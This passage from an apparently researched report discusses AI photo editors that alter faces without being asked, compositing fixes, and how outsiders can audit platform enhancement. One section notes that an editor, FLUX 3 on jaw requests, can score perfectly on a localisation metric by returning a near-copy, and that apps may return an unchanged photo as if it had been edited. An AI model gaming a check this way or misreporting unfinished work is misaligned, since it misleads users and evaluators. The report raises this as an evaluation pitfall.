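Compositing raised the median slightly in nine of the ten comparisons, and from 0.803 to 0.820 across all editors and both requests. Each condition had at most eight faces, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

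The colour measurements show a much larger effect. In the upper part of the face, where neither request should have changed anything but the nose, the median colour difference from the original fell from 3.14 to 0.04. In the target region it fell only from 6.6 to 6.1, so the composites kept most of the requested edit. Restoring someone's forehead wrinkles barely raised the similarity score, perhaps because face-recognition networks give little weight to skin texture. The score also still reflects the new nose or jaw.

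Some improvement outside the mask was inevitable because the method copies those pixels from the original. The more informative result is that the composites mostly kept the requested edit and still looked like one photograph. But when an editor narrowed the jaw, the old outline sometimes showed faintly through the blend. On faces in profile, early versions pasted a translucent "ghost nose" onto the cheek. The median price was about five cents per image, the same as with the prompt alone.

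Ilyosbekov fixed the ghost noses by skipping the composite when the head is turned too far, so the app returns the editor's picture unchanged. That is reasonable for an experiment but a poor rule for a product, because people photographed from the side would lose the protection without knowing it. An app should show them the original and explain that it couldn't confine the edit.

### How an editor can score well by doing nothing

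To summarise how well an edit stayed in place, Ilyosbekov divides the colour change in the target region by the total of that change and the change in the protected region:

localisation = target change / (target change + protected change)

If the target changes by 6.6 and the protected region by 3.1, the score is 6.6 / (6.6 + 3.1), or about 0.68. An editor can get a perfect score of 1 by leaving the protected region unchanged.

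On the jaw and neck request, FLUX 3 returned near-copies that scored a median of 1.000 with the prompt alone, although the median change in the target region was only 0.9, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 for the others. Ilyosbekov therefore warns that high localisation and high similarity together don't show that an edit took place. FLUX 3 did change noses, by 7.3, and left the rest of the face nearly untouched, so an editor can handle one request very well and fail at another.

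A company's specification should therefore set both a maximum for unrequested change and a minimum for the requested change. The app should also tell users when an edit failed instead of returning the same photo as if it had been edited.

A more basic limit of masks is that they restrict where the model can edit but not what it does there. If a user asks for a brighter smile, the mask will cover the mouth, but the model can still replace the person's teeth with ones that don't match their own. A mask also doesn't help when the request applies to the whole picture.

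### Strength limits, originals and previews

An app can limit the strength of a colour or brightness edit with the same formula, using one value of w for the entire picture. With w at 0.3, a change of 20 levels becomes 6. This doesn't work for changes of shape, because a jaw blended from two positions shows two outlines. For those edits, the app has to lower the model's strength setting, if it has one, or reject results that changed a face too much.

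The app should keep the original and measure every change against it, because small changes add up over several edits. Keeping the original also lets users undo an edit. Ilyosbekov advises anyone who deploys an editing system to keep the original, check that the person shown has authorised the edit, disclose that the result is synthetic and uncertain, and log which editor and settings produced it. The log matters because companies can replace the model behind a product name without notice. Users should also be able to delete the original, since someone who blurs a child's face before posting a photo may not want the unblurred version on a company's server.

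A before-and-after view is useful only if people can see what changed. When a phone shows a portrait 3,000 pixels wide on a screen 1,080 pixels wide, a tooth 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 22, and a user glancing at the whole picture could easily miss that the tooth is new. The view should open on the part of a face that changed most and include everyone in the photo, since users tend to look at themselves first.

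Few people will study a comparison every time. OpenAI reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools alone. An app could therefore compare the files automatically, let an evenly brightened photo through, and interrupt the user only when a face, a body or text has changed.

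## How outsiders can check what a system does

Outsiders can look for unrequested edits without a company's help by uploading a photo, downloading the version that other people see, and comparing the two. Rhett Shull did something close to this with one YouTube clip. An audit repeats the test with enough files, accounts and dates to estimate how often a platform edits uploads and whose faces it changes.

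### A paired-upload audit

An audit of this kind could have six steps:

1. Prepare test charts and portraits, and keep the originals.
2. Upload them from many accounts through the ordinary app, with its default settings, and decide at random which account posts which file.
3. Download the version that the platform shows viewers, once within an hour and again a day and a month later.
4. Resize and compress each original much as the platform does, to get a baseline copy.
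5. Line up the three versions and look for differences that resizing and compression don't explain.
6. Show people the original and downloaded portraits without saying which is which, and ask what changed.

Auditors can precisely measure changes in sharpness, brightness and noise using charts with fine lines, grey steps and patches of grain. But some enhancers act only on faces, and Tinder's enhancer looked for photos with technical problems, so an audit also needs portraits, including dim and blurry ones. The portraits should cover a range of skin tones and include people with freckles, scars or closed mouths, because users have complained about changes to such features.

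These people have to agree to more than an ordinary photo session, since their pictures will appear on a platform whose software may alter them. Synthetic faces avoid the consent problem, but their skin is often already smooth, and a platform that detects AI-generated pictures might treat them differently.

Exporting thousands of files in bulk is faster than downloading them one at a time. For *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to the models that made them, researchers uploaded pictures to Facebook in separate albums and retrieved them all with its "Download Your Information" function. On WeChat, they pasted pictures directly into a chat instead of sending them as files or originals. An auditor should check some of the exported files against what the app displays, in case the platform exports a different version. Upscaling during playback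 won't appear in any download, so testing for it requires capturing the screen.

### Separating enhancement from compression

Almost every uploaded photo comes back changed, so a difference from the original is weak evidence that the tool edited the content. A baseline copy that has only been resized and compressed shows how much of the difference those steps would cause by themselves.

Suppose a freckle is 10 brightness levels darker than the skin around it in the original, 7 levels darker in the baseline copy and 2 levels darker in the platform's version. Ordinary processing explains 3 of the 8 lost levels, and the other 5 suggest smoothing. Now suppose the edge of a shirt crease has a contrast of 40 levels in the original, 34 in the baseline and 46 in the platform's version. Comparing with the baseline suggests that the platform added 12 levels of contrast. This is a better estimate than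 the 6 levels found by comparing with the original, because compression should have softened the edge.

The baseline's accuracy depends on how well the auditor guesses the platform's settings. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) found that most platforms resized a photo only under certain conditions based on its longest side, then set that side to a fixed length. These thresholds differ between platforms and can change. A JPEG file contains the tables that determine how coarsely the software rounded the detail, so an auditor can copy them from the downloaded photo. Resizing is harder to reproduce because formulas differ, and some sharpen edges slightly. The auditor should therefore make several baseline copies with different formulas and count only the changes in the downloaded photo that appear in none of them.

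Researchers have detected an enhancement step on Facebook by comparing uploads with downloads. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) reports that Sun and colleagues found Facebook converted each photo, resized it if it exceeded 2,048 pixels, applied a filter to improve its appearance, and compressed it as a JPEG. The filter adapted so much to each picture that researchers had trouble working out exactly what it did. Another team trained neural networks to imitate the resizing and filtering. An auditor may likewise be able to show that a platform enhances photos but not predict how it will change a particular photo.

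### Many accounts, many dates

Platforms often try a new feature on a small share of accounts. If a platform enhances uploads from 2 percent of accounts, an audit with 20 accounts has a 67 percent chance of missing the feature (0.98²⁰). With 150 accounts, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The accounts should also differ in creation date, country and type of phone. A platform may leave brand-new accounts out of its experiments, in which case an audit that used only new accounts would find nothing, no matter how many it used. Location matters too, since Tinder paused its tool in 13 US states.

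Audits also have to be repeated, because a platform can start or stop an experiment at any time. Viewers first noticed the strange look of YouTube Shorts in June 2025, so a test that spring might have found no problem. Uploading the same few files every week would help date a change. Downloading older uploads again would show whether the platform had since processed them.

### How many uploads are enough

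Suppose 300 uploads, each from a different account, come back without an altered face. If the platform altered 1 percent of faces, the chance of seeing no alterations in 300 uploads would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A rate of about 1 percent is still possible, and would mean 10,000 altered faces in a million photos.

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* independent tests find no cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. An auditor who wants to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 test uploads with no cases.

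The uploads need to be independent. If the platform decides account by account whether to enhance photos, an auditor who uploads 300 photos from ten accounts observes only ten decisions. The platform could still be enhancing photos for as many as 26 percent of accounts.

Comparing two groups requires a different calculation. Seo and colleagues reported that editing models lightened 72 percent or more of the outputs for Indian and Black people's portraits and 44 percent for White people's. The number of portraits needed in each group to detect a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂ is about

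n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if there were no real gap, the test would wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For 0.72 and 0.44, p̄ is 0.58 and the formula gives (1.368 + 0.562)² / 0.0784, or about 48 portraits per group.

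Smaller gaps need far more portraits. Telling 50 percent from 44 percent takes nearly 1,100 per group.

An audit that aims to estimate rates should test more faces rather than edit the same ones many times. Seo and colleagues had 12 portraits per racial group and gave each editor 20 instructions for every portrait, producing 240 outputs per group from each editor. If the results for the same portrait had a correlation of 0.5, those 240 outputs would provide only as much information as about 23 independent ones (240 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)).

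### What to record besides the pixels

The pixels don't show whether an edit was silent or whether the uploader could undo it, so an audit should also answer these questions:

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Did the platform tell the uploader? | Save every notice and upload screen, with the time each appeared |
| Did refusing work? | Turn the feature off on a random half of the accounts and compare the two halves |
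| Could the uploader get the original back? | Use the restore or download function and compare the result with the file she uploaded |
| Did marks and provenance records survive? | Upload signed and watermarked files, then check what remains and whether the platform recorded its own edits |

Testing whether an opt-out switch works is informative only if the platform often enhances files by default. If the platform enhanced photos from 30 of 100 accounts with the default setting and from none of 100 accounts that opted out, the switch clearly has an effect. But if it enhances photos from only 2 percent of accounts by default, an auditor would expect only two enhanced accounts in 100 even if the switch were broken, so finding none would be weak evidence that it works.

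The auditor can check the recovered original with two of the comparisons in *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020): one of the whole files' hashes and one of the pixels. If the hashes differ but the pixels match, the platform returned the same picture with different accompanying data, for example without the capture date.

### What researchers have tested so far

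Published audits of live platforms are rare, and none seems to have tested YouTube's or Tinder's AI enhancement on a large sample of faces. The closest research mostly aimed to trace files or protect them from alteration. The 2020 study looked for hidden watermarks by uploading 30 photos at each of several resolutions from two profiles on each network. Two profiles are enough to study processing that a network applies to everyone, but probably too few to detect an experiment limited to some users.

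Researchers have studied more directly how beauty filters change faces. *OpenFilter* (2022) introduced a framework that applies social media filters to existing photo collections, which is otherwise hard for researchers to do. The researchers chose eight popular Instagram filters, including one by a creator with 10.2 million followers. They acknowledged that some sampling bias was unavoidable and that the filters reflected feminine ideals of beauty.

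*Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) used the same approach to investigate whether such filters favour white standards of beauty. It applied eight Instagram filters to FairFace, the public dataset that Seo and colleagues later used for their portraits. Earlier work with the filtered faces had found that the filters made different people look more alike. But users choose these filters, so the studies can't show how often a platform changes a face without the user's permission.

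### Outside tests and internal records

Outsiders could learn things from a company's records that they can't learn from their own tests. Logs may list which files the software processed and which model version it used. Records of A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a feature, would show who was in an experiment and what the company measured.

Such records would also greatly reduce the work of testing. If a platform enhances 2 percent of clips, an auditor would have to upload about 15,000 to get 300 enhanced ones. With the records, the auditor could pick 300 enhanced clips directly.

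But logs, like provenance records, contain only what the company knows about its edits, so someone still has to compare the original and edited pictures. The best audit would use the logs to choose a sample and have people outside the company judge the faces.

Some internal information is already public because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a new public library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant and get page references. An auditor could search it for mentions of photo enhancement. But the reports concentrate on broad risks such as illegal content and harm to children, so they may not mention a filter that sharpens faces.

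### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Vetted researchers at research institutions |
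| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| How long it takes | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for a decision, though the regulator can extend this |
| Use for an enhancement audit | Shows the published version | Could include originals, logs and experiment records |

Public data can't replace paired uploads, because the original file usually isn't public. The data also may not match what viewers see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that the DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible data", so platforms decide which formats and account types to include. An auditor should therefore download test files through the ordinary app.

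Non-public data would be much more useful. The procedural rules that the EU adopted in 2025 give A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request. A platform can't refuse a request just because the data is commercially sensitive, though the regulator can impose stricter security.

Both kinds of research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A study of whether automatic enhancement lightens dark skin could qualify, since discrimination is one of the listed risks. A study of smoothing and teenagers' mental health could also qualify, but a study of one musician's odd-looking hair probably would not.

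Researchers must also know what to ask for, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may not know enough about a platform's internal data to specify it. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes from a conference talk, reports that these were still superficial in September 2026. Outside tests can help, because an auditor who has found smoothed faces on particular dates can request the experiment records for those dates.

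The non-public route has produced very little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reported on 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any.

In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their application for TikTok data on political content was rejected. They applied on 28 October 2025, when the application portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions. The Irish regulator, which decides on applications for TikTok data, found that they had not justified the data they wanted or shown that they could keep it secure. It also found that they had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in one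 of its official languages. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

The law also leaves out many of the companies that edit faces. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). YouTube and Instagram were already on it, but Tinder apparently is not, and neither are phone cameras or stand-alone editing apps. Researchers outside the EU may have no equivalent right. A UK taskforce concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

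### Terms of service

A paired-upload audit can break a platform's rules even if every file belongs to the auditor. YouTube's terms generally forbid automated access and unauthorised downloads, and Facebook allows each person only one personal account. An auditor who opens 150 accounts may lose them all before the audit ends.

The Commission has limited how far platforms can use such terms against researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One concerned researchers' access to public data, including terms that barred independent collection, such as scraping (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had 90 working days to fix this breach (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). But the decision concerned access to public information, so it doesn't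 clearly protect auditors who create false accounts.

Meta and TikTok have also faced proceedings over researchers' access to public data, and the European Commission preliminarily found both in breach in October 2025. Its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (2026) announced a partial settlement with Meta on 30 November. The settlement covers reporting and complaints and doesn't mention researchers, so the data access part of the case is apparently still open.

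Recruiting volunteers avoids much of this trouble. Each person can post a test photo from their own account, export it and give both versions to the auditor. Volunteers' accounts are also more typical than new ones, and the platform has less reason to object. On a dating app, this approach also avoids showing fake profiles to other users. However, it is slower, and volunteers may be unusually interested in AI.

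### What an audit cannot show

An audit can show that a platform lightens some people's skin more than others', but not whether anyone intended it. The cause might be a deliberate choice, biased training data or a brightness setting that nobody tested on dark skin. Internal documents might show the cause, though even the platform's engineers may not know it.

A test that finds no problems applies only to the versions, accounts and files tested. The platform may work differently in another country, or switch to a new model the next day. Published results should therefore include the dates, app versions and settings, so that others can repeat the test and see what has changed.

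Large audits will often rely on AI models to compare the pictures. A model trained on the same kinds of images as the editor may treat lighter, smoother skin as normal and fail to report the change. To reduce this risk, Seo and colleagues used two models from different companies and had people review cases where the scores differed by two points or more. But two models can agree because they share a bias. People also rated some of the same pictures for how well the editor had followed the instruction. The models' average scores were higher than theirs for all three editors, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of five.

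A biased judge can even make an audit show a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose an enhancer smooths away freckles on half the faces in each of two groups, but the judge misses 30 percent of the changes on dark skin and 10 percent on light skin. The audit would then report changes to 35 percent of the dark-skinned faces and 45 percent of the light-skinned ones, so the enhancer would seem to alter dark-skinned faces less often. Auditors can check for this by giving the judge pairs of photos with changes they made themselves, in equal numbers for each group, and counting how many it misses. They should also measure skin colour directly and ask some of the people in the portraits whether the pictures still look like them.
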